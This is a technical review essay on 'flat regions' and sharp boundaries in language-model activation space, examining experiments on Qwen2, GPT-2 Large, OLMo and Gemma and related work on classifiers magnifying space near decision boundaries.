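### Counting gates in Qwen2-0.5B

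Janiak and colleagues applied the idea of linear regions to the flat regions of a language model. For pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, they counted how many of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign between the two ends of the interpolation. Typically hundreds or thousands did, but the curves for such pairs usually show a single jump. Janiak and colleagues conclude that flat regions are much larger than polytopes.

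They rightly call the count a "weak lower bound" on the number of walls the path crosses. It covers only one layer, although the interpolated activation passes through 23 layers with about 112,000 gates in total. It also compares only the endpoints, so a gate that opens partway along the path and closes again counts as unchanged, and one that switches three times counts once. Such repeated switching could be common in the last layer, because the earlier layers have already bent the path.

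Though an underestimate, the count rules out the simplest version of the threshold explanation, in which each boundary is one unit switching on. If every threshold produced a visible jump, the curve would have hundreds of jumps, so the typical sign change must have an effect too small to see. This agrees with the arithmetic for Swish, whose output passes smoothly through zero where its input changes sign.

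The count is weaker evidence about the size of flat regions because it does not show where along the path the sign changes occur. Suppose the activation entering the last layer is already nearly constant for the first 40% of the path, then jumps, then is nearly constant again. The last layer's gates would mostly switch during the jump, so there could be hundreds of sign changes even if few gates in that layer switched within each flat region. Flat regions contain many polytopes only if gates switch inside them.

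Gates in the early layers probably do change sign while the output barely moves. The input to the first MLP after the interpolation still changes at a fairly steady rate, so the sign changes there should be spread along the path. If 1,000 gates in that MLP switch in total, about 400 should switch in the first 40% of the path, where the output is nearly flat. A count over all layers at each of the 50 interpolation steps would settle the matter. Janiak and colleagues call the count direct evidence in their appendix, but in their discussion they describe the evidence on size as indirect and say that directly estimating the size or number of flat regions would strengthen the claim.

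The count of sign changes also lacks a baseline. A gate with random weights and no bias has opposite signs at two activations with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. At 60°, about 1,600 of the 4,864 gates (a third) would change sign, and at 90° half would. An untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B could therefore show counts in the same range, although untrained models in the same study give nearly straight curves. We should expect many sign changes between any two fairly different activations, whether or not a boundary lies between them.

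Networks with a boundary must differ from those without one in how their thresholds combine. If 1,000 units switch on at evenly spaced points along the path, and each raises the slope of the output by the same amount, the output follows a parabola. It covers 16% of its distance after 40% of the path and 64% after 80%, with no boundary anywhere. If instead 500 units that raise the slope switch on near 40% of the path, and 500 that lower it by the same amount switch on near 60%, the output is flat, climbs steeply and is flat again. Both cases have the same nonlinearity and number of thresholds, and only the learned weights differ.

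A few units with very large outgoing weights could also produce the jump, while the other units switch with no visible effect. The Qwen2 count can't exclude this because it counts all gates equally, whether they decide the next word or hardly matter. In GPT-2 Large, threshold crossings per unit of distance increase at the boundary, which fits coordinated switching somewhat better, but this measure also counts every unit equally. Distinguishing between these explanations would require holding individual gates fixed along the path and checking how many must be fixed before the jump disappears.

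## GPT-2 Large with attention or MLP outputs held fixed

In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim ran a coarser version of this test on GPT-2 Large, holding whole blocks fixed along the path instead of single gates. They fixed the outputs of all the attention blocks first, then those of all the MLPs. Their results are the most direct evidence on which component of a language model produces flat regions.

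As in their test without normalization, Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated the last token's activation between two prompts that differ only in their last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They followed the hybrid path, which keeps the activation from becoming unusually short, and measured the relative output distance from both endpoints.

In GPT-2 Large, the curves for some pairs are flat, jump, and are flat again, while others are fairly straight. Shinkle and Heimersheim show an example of each kind, so the straight one serves as a comparison.

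### Freezing one kind of block

To freeze attention, they replaced the output of the attention block in every layer with its average over all the steps of the path. They did the same for the MLPs in a separate experiment. With attention frozen, a layer computes

x′ = x + ā, then x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

and with the MLPs frozen it computes

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x)), then x″ = x′ + m̄

where ā and m̄ are that layer's averages, which stay the same at every step.

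Freezing the attention outputs changed the curves only a little and left the flat regions in place, while freezing the MLP outputs removed them completely. Shinkle and Heimersheim conclude that variation in the MLP outputs is necessary and largely sufficient for flat regions.

They reason that any variation left in the output must come from the blocks that are not frozen. But they overlook the direct path, which on its own would give a nearly straight curve. The experiment therefore shows that attention by itself makes no jump large enough to stand out against the direct path, though attention's response could still be quite nonlinear.

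The claim that MLPs are sufficient to produce flat regions rests on the curves with attention frozen. But normalization is still active in that experiment, and attention is still active in the version of GPT-2 Large without normalization, which also has flat regions. Freezing attention in that version would leave the GELU units as the only nonlinearity between the inserted activation and the logits, so any flat regions that remained would have to come from them.

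Replacing an output with its average can also disturb the network. Suppose an MLP's output stays close to one vector for the first half of the path and close to another for the second half. The average lies midway between them, unlike the output for either prompt. Later layers receive an unusual input at every step, even at the two ends, and this happens in dozens of layers at once. Some of the flattening may have disappeared because the network no longer worked normally. Freezing each MLP at its output for the first prompt would test this, because the network would be undisturbed at that end of the path.

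Attention also had only a small role in these prompts, because "The house was big" is four words long and the first three are the same in both prompts. Attention would matter more if the last word determined which earlier fact is needed, so the small effect of freezing it may not carry over to longer prompts. The evidence is also limited to curves for example pairs in a single model from 2019.

Finlayson and colleagues provide some support from newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They write that the effect is "primarily mediated by feedforward layers", another name for MLPs, citing Shinkle and Heimersheim and their own observations. They did not test this separately, but used it to justify removing the context in some experiments, so that a token could attend only to itself and to the marker at the beginning of the text.

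One of these experiments rotated activations in Llama along the direction that separates English from Chinese text. The output of layers 16 to 19 changed slowly in two stretches and faster between them. The model's next token was English in the first stretch and Chinese in the second. Two neighbouring flat regions can therefore occur without attention to a longer context, though attention could still have shifted weight between the marker and the token itself.

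### More layers, sharper boundaries

To find out whether one layer's MLP contributes most or many MLPs each contribute a little, Shinkle and Heimersheim varied the layer where they inserted the activation and the layer where they measured its effect.

They first inserted the activation early and read out at every later layer. Each successive layer made the flat regions flatter and the boundary sharper. They then kept the readout at the last layer and moved the insertion point. The earlier they inserted the activation, the flatter the curve was at both ends.

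Both experiments vary the number of layers in between and their position in the model at the same time. A further experiment kept the number fixed and moved the stretch of layers through the network. Longer stretches gave sharper boundaries. For stretches of equal length, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones, but flat regions still formed when the interpolation was late in the model.

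The layers thus seem to have a similar effect that varies in strength, with no single layer responsible. The weaker effect of late layers might be due to activation vectors growing with depth. The comparison between early and late stretches is also imperfect, because by a late layer the network has already processed the two prompts differently. The endpoints may therefore be further apart, and the path between them may pass through activations that the model would never produce on its own.

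### How small bends add up

Shinkle and Heimersheim's explanation for the build-up is that if every MLP is somewhat more sensitive near the middle of the path than near the ends, these differences multiply from layer to layer.

A one-dimensional example shows how fast this can happen. It is an illustration and does not come from fitting a model to GPT-2 Large. Let t be the position between the first prompt (0) and the second (1), and let every layer apply

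f(t) = 3t² − 2t³

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are. Its slope is 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 in the middle and zero at the ends. By the chain rule, the slope in the middle is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, after five layers and about 58 after ten. All other points drift towards the nearer end:

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
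| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The middle fifth of the path accounts for 30% of the movement after one layer, which would hardly look like a boundary, and 94% after five layers.

The function f is too strong at the ends, where its slope of zero removes small changes completely. A much weaker bend is enough in a deep network. If each layer applies 0.8t + 0.2f(t), the slope is 1.1 in the middle and 0.8 at the ends, and a plot of a single layer would look almost straight. Over the 35 layers after the first in GPT-2 Large, these slopes would multiply to about 28 in the middle and 0.0004 at the ends. MLPs that are each close to linear could therefore produce a sharp boundary together.

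But this works only if each layer stretches the same part of the range that the previous layer stretched, as every layer in the example does with the middle. If every second layer applied the inverse of f, which compresses the middle and stretches the ends, each pair of layers would cancel out, and the curve would stay straight however many pairs were stacked. The GELU formula does not determine which activations a layer stretches or whether the next layer stretches them further, because both depend on the weights.

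### Sensitivity and threshold crossings along the path

Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Large itself. They found that the L² distance between activations at successive steps peaks at the boundary. The shape of the curve nearly guarantees this peak, although an activation could move a long way while keeping the same relative distance from both endpoints.

They also computed the Jacobian of each layer's MLP at every step of the path. Its size, measured as for layer normalization, gives the MLP's overall sensitivity. This sensitivity spikes where the steps are largest. The spike is broad in early layers and narrower in deep ones.

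Shinkle and Heimersheim point out that the narrowing is expected, given how the points move. The interpolation starts with evenly spaced steps, but the layers push the points towards the two endpoints, so few points are still near the boundary in later layers. In the example with f, 80 of 100 evenly spaced points start between 0.1 and 0.9, but only about 14 are still there after five layers. A sensitive zone with the same width in every layer would therefore look narrower in the deep layers when plotted against the step number.

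The overall size of a Jacobian is also a crude measure, because it covers all directions while the path follows only one at a time. GPT-2 Large has activations with 1,280 coordinates. If an MLP scaled changes in every direction by 0.5, its Jacobian would have a size of 17.9. Raising the factor to 5 in the direction of the path alone would increase the size only to 18.6, so a large increase along the path can be hard to detect. The spike could also come from directions that the path does not take.

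Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the step to get the MLP's response along the path. This would help distinguish cancellation from stretching, because the output of an MLP that cancels a small step δ changes by about −δ, while the output of an MLP that is insensitive to the step barely changes. Low sensitivity in the MLP is therefore not evidence that the layer removes the change.

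They then counted threshold crossings, the GELU units in a layer whose output had switched to or from positive since the previous step, and divided the count by the distance the MLP's input had moved. Without the division, the count would rise at the boundary because the steps are larger there. The density of crossings still rises moderately at the boundary, fairly consistently across layers. It does not rise elsewhere on the path, or for the pair of prompts without flat regions.

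This measurement shows where along the path the units switch, which the count in Qwen2-0.5B could not show. Janiak and colleagues argue that polytopes do not correspond to differences in meaning. The GPT-2 Large result is compatible with that, because crossing a single wall between polytopes can leave the meaning unchanged even if many walls close together mark a boundary.

The higher density does not show that the crossings cause the jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest repeating the measurement in the OPT models, which use ReLU. The Jacobian of a ReLU MLP is a sum with one term per active unit, so an experimenter could calculate how much each crossing adds to the sensitivity. That would help identify the units responsible, if there are only a few.

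### Why nonlinearity is only part of the answer

One commenter on the post called the result obvious, reasoning that only something nonlinear can produce flat regions and sharp boundaries, so the MLPs' nonlinearity had to be responsible. The commenter compared each layer to a fold in elastic paper that stretches at the crease, and argued that many layers together would produce the observed curves. The commenter ruled out attention because it only rotates vectors to measure how well they align.

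Shinkle broadly agreed about the MLPs but thought attention could plausibly have been responsible too, because of its softmax. Shinkle constructed two residual-stream vectors, each with a query that matched the key of a different token. Interpolating between them gave an attention output with two flat stretches and a jump. The freezing experiment was necessary because the formulas alone were not enough to identify the responsible component.

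The commenter is right in general, since a linear network would give a straight curve. But both of Shinkle and Heimersheim's example pairs pass through the same MLPs with the same GELU units, and only one pair has flat regions, so the existence of a nonlinearity cannot explain the difference. It also does not explain where the boundary lies, or why MLPs in many layers become more sensitive at the same place.

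Locating the effect in the MLPs also doesn't show what it is for, because MLPs could produce it under any of several explanations that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss. The network might be correcting errors in particular features. Flat regions might reflect a more general robustness that the network learned, whether or not it corrects errors. They could also arise because real activations lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and the network moves slightly displaced activations back onto it.

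### Layers that counteract the layer before them

Separate research suggests how a layer might cancel a change. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied what each layer adds to the residual stream when a model reads ordinary text, without interpolation. They computed the cosine similarity between the additions of every pair of layers, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

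Over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText, the additions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of roughly −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two additions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one. Additions from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or pointed in similar directions. As a baseline, Patrawala and colleagues compared the additions of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B on different tokens, and the average similarity was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The opposition therefore depends on both layers processing the same token.

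The pattern appears in the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Most of the counteracting comes from MLPs, whose additions oppose those of both the preceding MLP and the preceding attention block. The additions of different attention blocks tend to point in similar directions.

The opposition also appears in Gemma 2, which normalizes the blocks' outputs as well as their inputs, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes the outputs instead of the inputs. This is evidence against an explanation that Patrawala and colleagues considered, in which normalization removes the length of the residual stream from a block's input, so the block might add too much and the next layer would have to cancel some of it. The opposition is learned during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger and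 spread to more layers.

One experiment tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling what the earlier layer adds to the later layer's input. Doubling this addition made the later layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the later layer add something in the same direction, most clearly in early layers. Between these extremes, the similarity between the later layer's output and the original addition changed roughly linearly.

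They also used the later layer's Jacobian to find which parts of the addition it opposes. They averaged the matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric, then looked at the eigenvalues of the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's addition was largest. These directions accounted for at least 15% of the addition's variance. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer fully removes a small change along that direction, though it may write in other directions. In 50 cases where the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the layer removed some parts and strengthened others. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered near zero. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this directly.

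A block in a residual network needs values near −1 to cancel a change, and trained layers evidently can reach them. Finlayson and colleagues cite the work as earlier evidence of error correction.

But flat regions and opposition between neighbouring layers do not occur in the same models. GPT-2 has flat regions without the opposition, as do the Phi models that Janiak and colleagues studied. Gemma has the opposition, but they called it an exception to their finding of flat regions. The studies may have used different versions of these models. Still, the opposition does not seem necessary for flat regions. The similarity between layers' ordinary additions does not measure whether they cancel a change that an experimenter inserts, so GPT-2's layers might still do this.

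The tendency to restore a missing addition also complicates the freezing experiment. If later MLPs in GPT-2 Large compensate for frozen attention, the small change in the curves understates what attention does in the intact model. Patrawala and colleagues observed this compensation in Llama, but GPT-2 may behave differently.

The correction can produce a boundary only if it stops growing in proportion to the change at some point. Patrawala and colleagues found that it weakened when they amplified the earlier layer's addition far beyond its normal strength, possibly because the correction saturates. If so, it would largely cancel small changes but not larger ones, as at the edge of a flat region. However, they amplified what a layer had already written, whereas interpolation replaces one prompt's activation with another's. Measuring the eigenvalues along an interpolation path in Llama would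 show whether the layers cancel changes inside a flat region and stop doing so at its boundary.

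## OLMo and Qwen2: flat regions before, during and after training

Shinkle and Heimersheim tested only finished models, so their experiments cannot show when the flat regions in GPT-2 Large formed, or whether the same layers had them before training. Answering that requires comparing one architecture at several stages of training. Janiak and colleagues did this for two OLMo models, starting from random weights and using the checkpoints that OLMo's developers publish from throughout training.

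### A thousand pairs of book fragments

They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, each ten tokens long, from a collection of English books. For each pair, they ran the same straight-line interpolation as for the prompts ending in "very" and "in", and recorded the maximum slope of the resulting curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere, while a curve that covers the whole distance within a tenth of the path reaches a slope of 10. With 50 points, a curve that never falls can have a slope of at most 49.

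The earlier tokens of the first prompt stay in place along the whole path. If two prompts differ only in their last word, the end of the path reproduces the second prompt exactly. If the prompts are unrelated, the end of the path combines nine tokens from one passage with an activation from another, which no ordinary text would produce. The mismatch is probably mild, because after a single layer an activation still mostly reflects its own token.

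In models with random weights, the curves are close to straight. They get steeper during training, and the steepening levels off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Among fully trained models, larger ones have steeper curves in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

Larger models usually have more layers, which sharpened the boundary in GPT-2 Large, so part of the size effect could be an effect of depth:

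| Model | Layers after the interpolation | Coordinates per activation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 15 | 2,048 |
| OLMo-7B | 31 | 4,096 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 23 | 896 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 3,584 |

If every layer stretched the middle of the path by a factor of 1.1, the total stretch would be about 4 over 15 layers and about 19 over 31. Comparing the two OLMo models therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of depth. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain any difference in sharpness between them. Depth also cannot explain the steepening during training, since the number of layers stays the same.

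The maximum slope measures how steep the boundary is, but it is a poor measure of the flat regions on either side. A curve that rose steeply at the start and then levelled off would score just as high, although it would have no flat region around the first activation. The median curves help avoid this mistake because they would show an early rise.

### Slices through OLMo-7B

The typical maximum slope can rise because existing boundaries sharpen, or because new boundaries appear and more pairs of prompts fall on opposite sides of one. Janiak and colleagues mention a third possibility, that jumps might start out scattered along the path and later gather in one place, which would affect only the median curves. The scattering would affect an average more than a median, because if all the curves have the same shape and are only shifted sideways, their median has that shape too.

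To see whether existing boundaries sharpen, they mapped a flat, two-dimensional slice of OLMo-7B's activation space at successive checkpoints. Three activations A, B and C define the slice, and its points are

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point nearest to C on the line through A and B. Both α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map extends some way beyond the three activations. They inserted each point X into the network and coloured it by the result. Red is strongest where the output is closest to the output for A, green marks closeness to the output for B, and blue marks closeness to the output for C.

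Early in training, the colours blend smoothly. Later, areas of solid colour form around the three activations, and the transitions between them narrow. The boundaries between the same few regions therefore sharpen, but new regions may also appear.

Each colour on the maps comes from a separate run with the corresponding activation's own prompt as the context, so a point's mixture of red, green and blue does not describe a single output. Each distance is also divided by its largest value on the map, so the maps, like the curves, cannot be used to distinguish cancellation within a region from stretching between regions.

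In an online comment on the work, Janiak proposed that training both makes predictions within a region more alike, possibly because the model learns to correct errors, and splits existing regions as the model learns subtler differences between prompts.

### Meaning or the next word

The claim that regions match meaning began with six hand-made pairs of prompts tested on Qwen2-0.5B. The curves jump for the three dissimilar pairs and are nearly straight for the three similar ones. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions and similar ones probably share one.

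| Start of both prompts | Last words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | dissimilar |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | dissimilar |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | dissimilar |
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | similar |
| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | similar |
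| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | similar |

The labels do not follow meaning very closely. Calling "her" and calling "him" are nearly the same event, yet the pair is labelled dissimilar. The model's top prediction is "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second, and the other two dissimilar pairs also lead to different predictions. The readout is the last residual stream, from which the model computes its prediction, so a boundary between different next words would produce these curves whether or not it also separated meanings.

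The curves for similar pairs could also be straight just because the paths are short. Words such as "breathtaking" and "spectacular" probably have similar activations after the first layer, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. Comparing path lengths, or extending the short paths past the second activation, would show how much this matters.

Janiak and colleagues also sorted random pairs of prompts by maximum slope. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different tokens. This seems to show a link with the last token more than with meaning, although they present it as quantitative support for the link with meaning. The prompts in one low-slope pair end in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common except their last word. After one layer, the two activations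 of "the" are likely to be close together. In 13 of the 20 high-slope pairs they print, one prompt ends in a line break and the other does not, which is a difference in formatting as much as in meaning.

They themselves noticed that the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts is smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, and suggested that more capable models predict more precisely even when two prompts are very similar. This fits Janiak's idea of splitting regions, but it also weakens the claim about meaning, because "mist" and "dust" are just as similar in meaning when the model has more parameters. The abstract of the same group's workshop presentation, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), makes a weaker claim, that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

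Better-chosen prompts could test whether regions follow meaning or next-token prediction. "For lunch he ate a" and "For lunch he ate an" mean the same but cannot continue with the same word. "She put the spoon in the cup" and "She put the spoon in the drawer" describe different scenes, yet the next token could well be a full stop after both. If regions follow prediction, there should be a boundary between the activations of the first pair but not the second. If they follow meaning, only the second pair should have a boundary.

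Finlayson and colleagues report a case in which the difference lasts longer than one word. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found that many tokens of a response had two flat regions along the direction that separates refusals from helpful answers. Activations from a refusal lay in one region, and activations from an ordinary answer lay in the other. When they pushed only the activation of the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal region, the model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to lie there too.

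A refusal contains many different next words, so the word-by-word explanation fits this result less well. But the push may have changed only the first word or two, and the model then continued a text that already read like a refusal. The maps cover a few example responses, and the researchers chose the direction because it separates the two kinds of behaviour. Boundaries can evidently coincide with a meaningful difference, though most boundaries between unrelated prompts might still depend more on tokens.

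### What random weights leave open

The curves in untrained models are nearly straight, which is the strongest evidence in this work that training matters. Attention, normalization and the gates do not produce flat regions with sharp boundaries when they have their usual starting weights.

If a network as wide as Qwen2-0.5B starts with random weights of standard deviation 0.02, a common choice, the inputs to its gates have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Between −0.6 and 0.6, the slope of Swish rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.8, so the function isn't flat in this range. Attention starts out spread almost evenly across tokens, as in an untrained GPT-2. Swish and attention might still create flat regions at larger weights.

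If all the weights were ten times larger, typical gate inputs would reach −6 and 6, where the slope is almost exactly 0 or 1. Attention scores would grow a hundredfold, because the query and the key would each grow tenfold, and many heads would saturate. The blocks would also add far more to the residual stream, so the direct path would contribute a smaller share of the output. Training could therefore sharpen the curves partly by making the weights larger, without arranging them in any particular way.

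Activations can also keep growing late in training. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest activation value in the language model Ling-mini rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. A single extreme value is weak evidence about typical weights, but it illustrates why sharper curves at later checkpoints don't necessarily mean better organization.

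Random weights can create flat regions, but nothing makes those regions form around real activations. In a network with independent random weights, no direction in activation space is special. Averaged over many draws of the weights, the response to a small change depends only on the activation's length and its angles to the other tokens' vectors. Along a constant-norm path, the output should therefore change about as fast at the ends as in the middle, however large the weights are.

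The published curves for OLMo and Qwen2 cannot show whether the regions are placed in this way, because Janiak and colleagues plot medians. If a random network made one abrupt jump on every path, at a point equally likely to be anywhere along it, each curve would be flat, then steep, then flat again, with a high maximum slope. The median curve would jump sharply halfway along the path, since half of the curves would have jumped by then. Only an average would reveal that the jumps are scattered. A tenth of the curves would have jumped after a tenth of the path, two tenths after two tenths, and so on, so the average curve would be a straight line.

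Finlayson and colleagues plotted how fast the output changes along circles through pairs of real activations, averaged over 128 pairs. They did this for newer models from the same two families, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and for Llama 3.1 8B. The average speed is low at the activations and peaks between them. By the argument above, larger random weights should not produce this pattern. That argument is about averages over many networks, so a single model could show the pattern by chance, but it would be surprising if all three did. Larger weights may help make boundaries sharp, but the weights must fit the data for those boundaries to fall between real activations.

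How much of the sharpness comes from size alone is a question for better controls:

- In a random network with trained weight sizes, every matrix is random but has the same overall size as its trained counterpart. A stricter version also keeps the singular values, because a trained matrix may stretch a few directions far more than a random one of equal overall size.
- Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix keeps every value, including rare large ones, and destroys their arrangement.
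- Training on random labels, or on random next tokens in a language model, lets the weights grow and forces the network to tell examples apart, but leaves nothing meaningful to learn.

In the first two controls, the embeddings and the first layer should keep their trained weights, so that the path still runs between real activations. In the fully untrained models those parts are random too, so the endpoints change along with the layers being tested. If shuffled networks had curves as steep as trained ones, most of the sharpness would come from the size of the weights. The third control tests whether sharp boundaries depend on meaning. If they also appeared after training on random labels, that would show that a network can build them just by fitting its training data.

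Janiak and colleagues compared trained models only with randomly initialized ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim, and Finlayson and colleagues, both used only trained models. Finlayson and colleagues also ran a shuffled comparison, but it shuffles the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not test whether the flat regions are built in or learned.

### Gemma and the later studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found flat regions in many more fully trained models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report them in six, including Qwen3-1.7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. Heimersheim also worked on the 2024 study and the GPT-2 Large experiments. Finlayson and colleagues did not work on the 2024 study, so their results are a more independent confirmation. These later studies do not repeat the comparison across checkpoints, so evidence of how flat regions develop during training still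 comes mainly from two OLMo models.

Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as an exception but did not say which version they tested, show its curve or explain the result. Google had released two generations of Gemma models by September 2024. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception cannot apply to all Gemma models unless differences between the two groups' methods explain the conflicting results.

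Two features of Gemma might make its curves straighter. It multiplies the token embeddings by the square root of their number of coordinates before the first layer, a factor of about 60 in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. This could make the direct path large relative to what later blocks add, which would fit the weak growth of activations in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2 also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This nearly fixes the length of the added vector, up to a learned scale, so a block cannot suddenly add a much longer vector at a boundary.

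Gemma 2 has an extra saturating function, which replaces an attention score s with 50·tanh(s/50). This seems too weak to matter, since it only lowers a score of 20 to 19. Gemma 2 also limits its final logits in a similar way, but after the point where Janiak and colleagues measured.

Gemma may also divide its activation space more finely. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes residual-stream activations as overlapping clusters. In Gemma-2-2B, many clusters are narrow and belong to particular tokens, while those in Llama-3.1-8B more often cover a broad theme. Llama is four times the size, which could explain the difference, and the clusters describe where activations lie, not how sensitive the network is there. But if Gemma's flat regions were also narrow, a path between unrelated prompts might cross a dozen small boundaries, and a curve with that many small jumps would look almost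 straight.

The exception could also come from where the output was measured. Janiak and colleagues measured after the last layer, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim stopped one layer earlier because the last residual stream is known to behave atypically. They also rotated activations towards chosen directions rather than towards a second real activation. Interpolating between activations from pairs of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, and measuring after each of the last two layers, would show whether the last layer hides the flat regions.

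## Classifiers that stretch space at class boundaries

It is hard to tell whether a language model's boundaries follow meaning because prompts, unlike a classifier's training images, have no labels. An experimenter can also locate a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where its predicted class changes, by running the classifier on enough images. If training determines where a network is sensitive, the network should respond weakly to changes around the training images and strongly to changes where two classes meet.

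Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues tested this prediction in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023). The idea came from Amari and Wu, who around the turn of the century improved the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, by enlarging the space near its decision boundary by hand. A neural network might learn to do this in ordinary training.

### Measuring how much a patch grows

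For a network with two inputs, let J be the Jacobian of the features (the values of the hidden units) with respect to the inputs. A small square of inputs with area A becomes a small parallelogram in feature space with area A · √det(JᵀJ). The volume factor, √det(JᵀJ), measures how much the network magnifies a small patch of inputs. It is the product of J's singular values, which are the amounts by which J stretches lengths along its main directions. If J triples lengths along one main direction and doubles them along the other, the volume factor is 6.

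For a single layer of n hidden units, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues write the determinant as a sum over pairs of units:

det(JᵀJ) = (1/n²) Σ Mⱼₖ² φ′(zⱼ)² φ′(zₖ)²

Here φ′(zⱼ) is the slope of unit j at its current input, and Mⱼₖ is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the incoming weight vectors of units j and k. A pair adds to the volume factor only where both units are in their steep range and respond to different directions.

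In this formula, each sigmoid unit's output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, so it is steep only within a strip of the input plane. Where the strips of two units cross, the units together magnify a small patch. The S-shape is built in, while the learned weights determine where the strips lie, how narrow they are and where they cross.

In the first experiment, networks with 5, 20 or 250 such units learned to separate points above and below the curve y = (3/5) sin(7x − 1). Before training, the peaks of the volume factor had no clear relation to the curve. As training shaped the decision boundary, the peaks moved close to it. The network with 5 units resolved the curve poorly, while the one with 250 units formed a clear ridge along it. The number of pairs may explain the difference, since 5 units form 10 pairs and 250 units form 31,125.

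The volume factor was always largest near the crests of the sine curve, where the boundary bends. The formula suggests that this is because the weight vectors of the units that respond around a bend differ more in direction. Along a straight stretch they can be nearly parallel, which makes Mⱼₖ small however fast the features change across the boundary. The volume factor can therefore understate how sharp a straight boundary is.

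In a network with three hidden layers of eight units each, every layer magnified the area near the boundary, and the contrast with the rest of the plane grew from layer to layer. Successive layers in GPT-2 Large also sharpened its boundaries.

### Wide networks before training

By the same symmetry argument as for untrained language models, random weights should not favour the places where classes meet. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove this for an infinitely wide hidden layer with independent, normally distributed weights. In that case

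JᵀJ = e^Ω · (I + 2Ω′ xxᵀ)

where x is the input and Ω is a function of its squared length only, with derivative Ω′. The volume factor therefore depends on how far an input is from the origin and not on its direction. With S-shaped units it falls steadily with distance, and with units that square their input it rises. Deep networks have the same symmetry if all their layers are infinitely wide.

The proof holds for any weight variance, so even large random weights cannot make a wide network sensitive between two classes and insensitive within them, unless the classes differ only in the length of their inputs. The proof covers fully connected networks, not transformers, so the untrained OLMo models are still more direct evidence for language models.

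Even one training example breaks the symmetry between directions. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues calculate the first correction to the volume factor for a wide network with squaring units that must output 0 for the input (1, 1). They use Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible weights instead of training one set. The correction shrinks the factor everywhere, but about six times as much for inputs in line with (1, 1) as for inputs of the same length at right angles to it.

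### Digits and photographs

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to classify MNIST digits with over 95% accuracy. They blended an image of a 7 step by step into an image of a 6 and computed the volume factor for each blend. The factor had no clear pattern before training, but after training it was low near the two real images and high in the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changed. For blends of a 7, a 6 and a 1, the factor was large where several decision boundaries met.

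They found the same pattern in a ResNet-34, an image classifier with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The version with GELU units reached 92% test accuracy, and a version with ReLU units behaved similarly. The contrast between the class boundaries and their surroundings was smallest after the first of the network's four blocks and largest after the last.

The volume factor rose even around decision boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, so high sensitivity goes with a change in the network's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Blending alone does not explain the sensitivity. A blend of a horse and a frog looks like a double exposure, but so do blends of three correctly classified images from the same class, and the volume factor showed no expansion among those. For MNIST, generated digits that were ambiguous but less artificial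 than blends also had larger volume factors on average than clean digits.

The final softmax cannot explain these results, because the ResNet's features are the 512 values before its last linear layer. Nayebi and Ganguli found magnification at the output probabilities in 2017, but Zavatone-Veth and colleagues remark that it is in some sense unavoidable there, since a network that classifies correctly has to change its output at the boundary. Magnification in the hidden features is more informative, because those features could instead change steadily across the whole path, with the decision made in the last layer.

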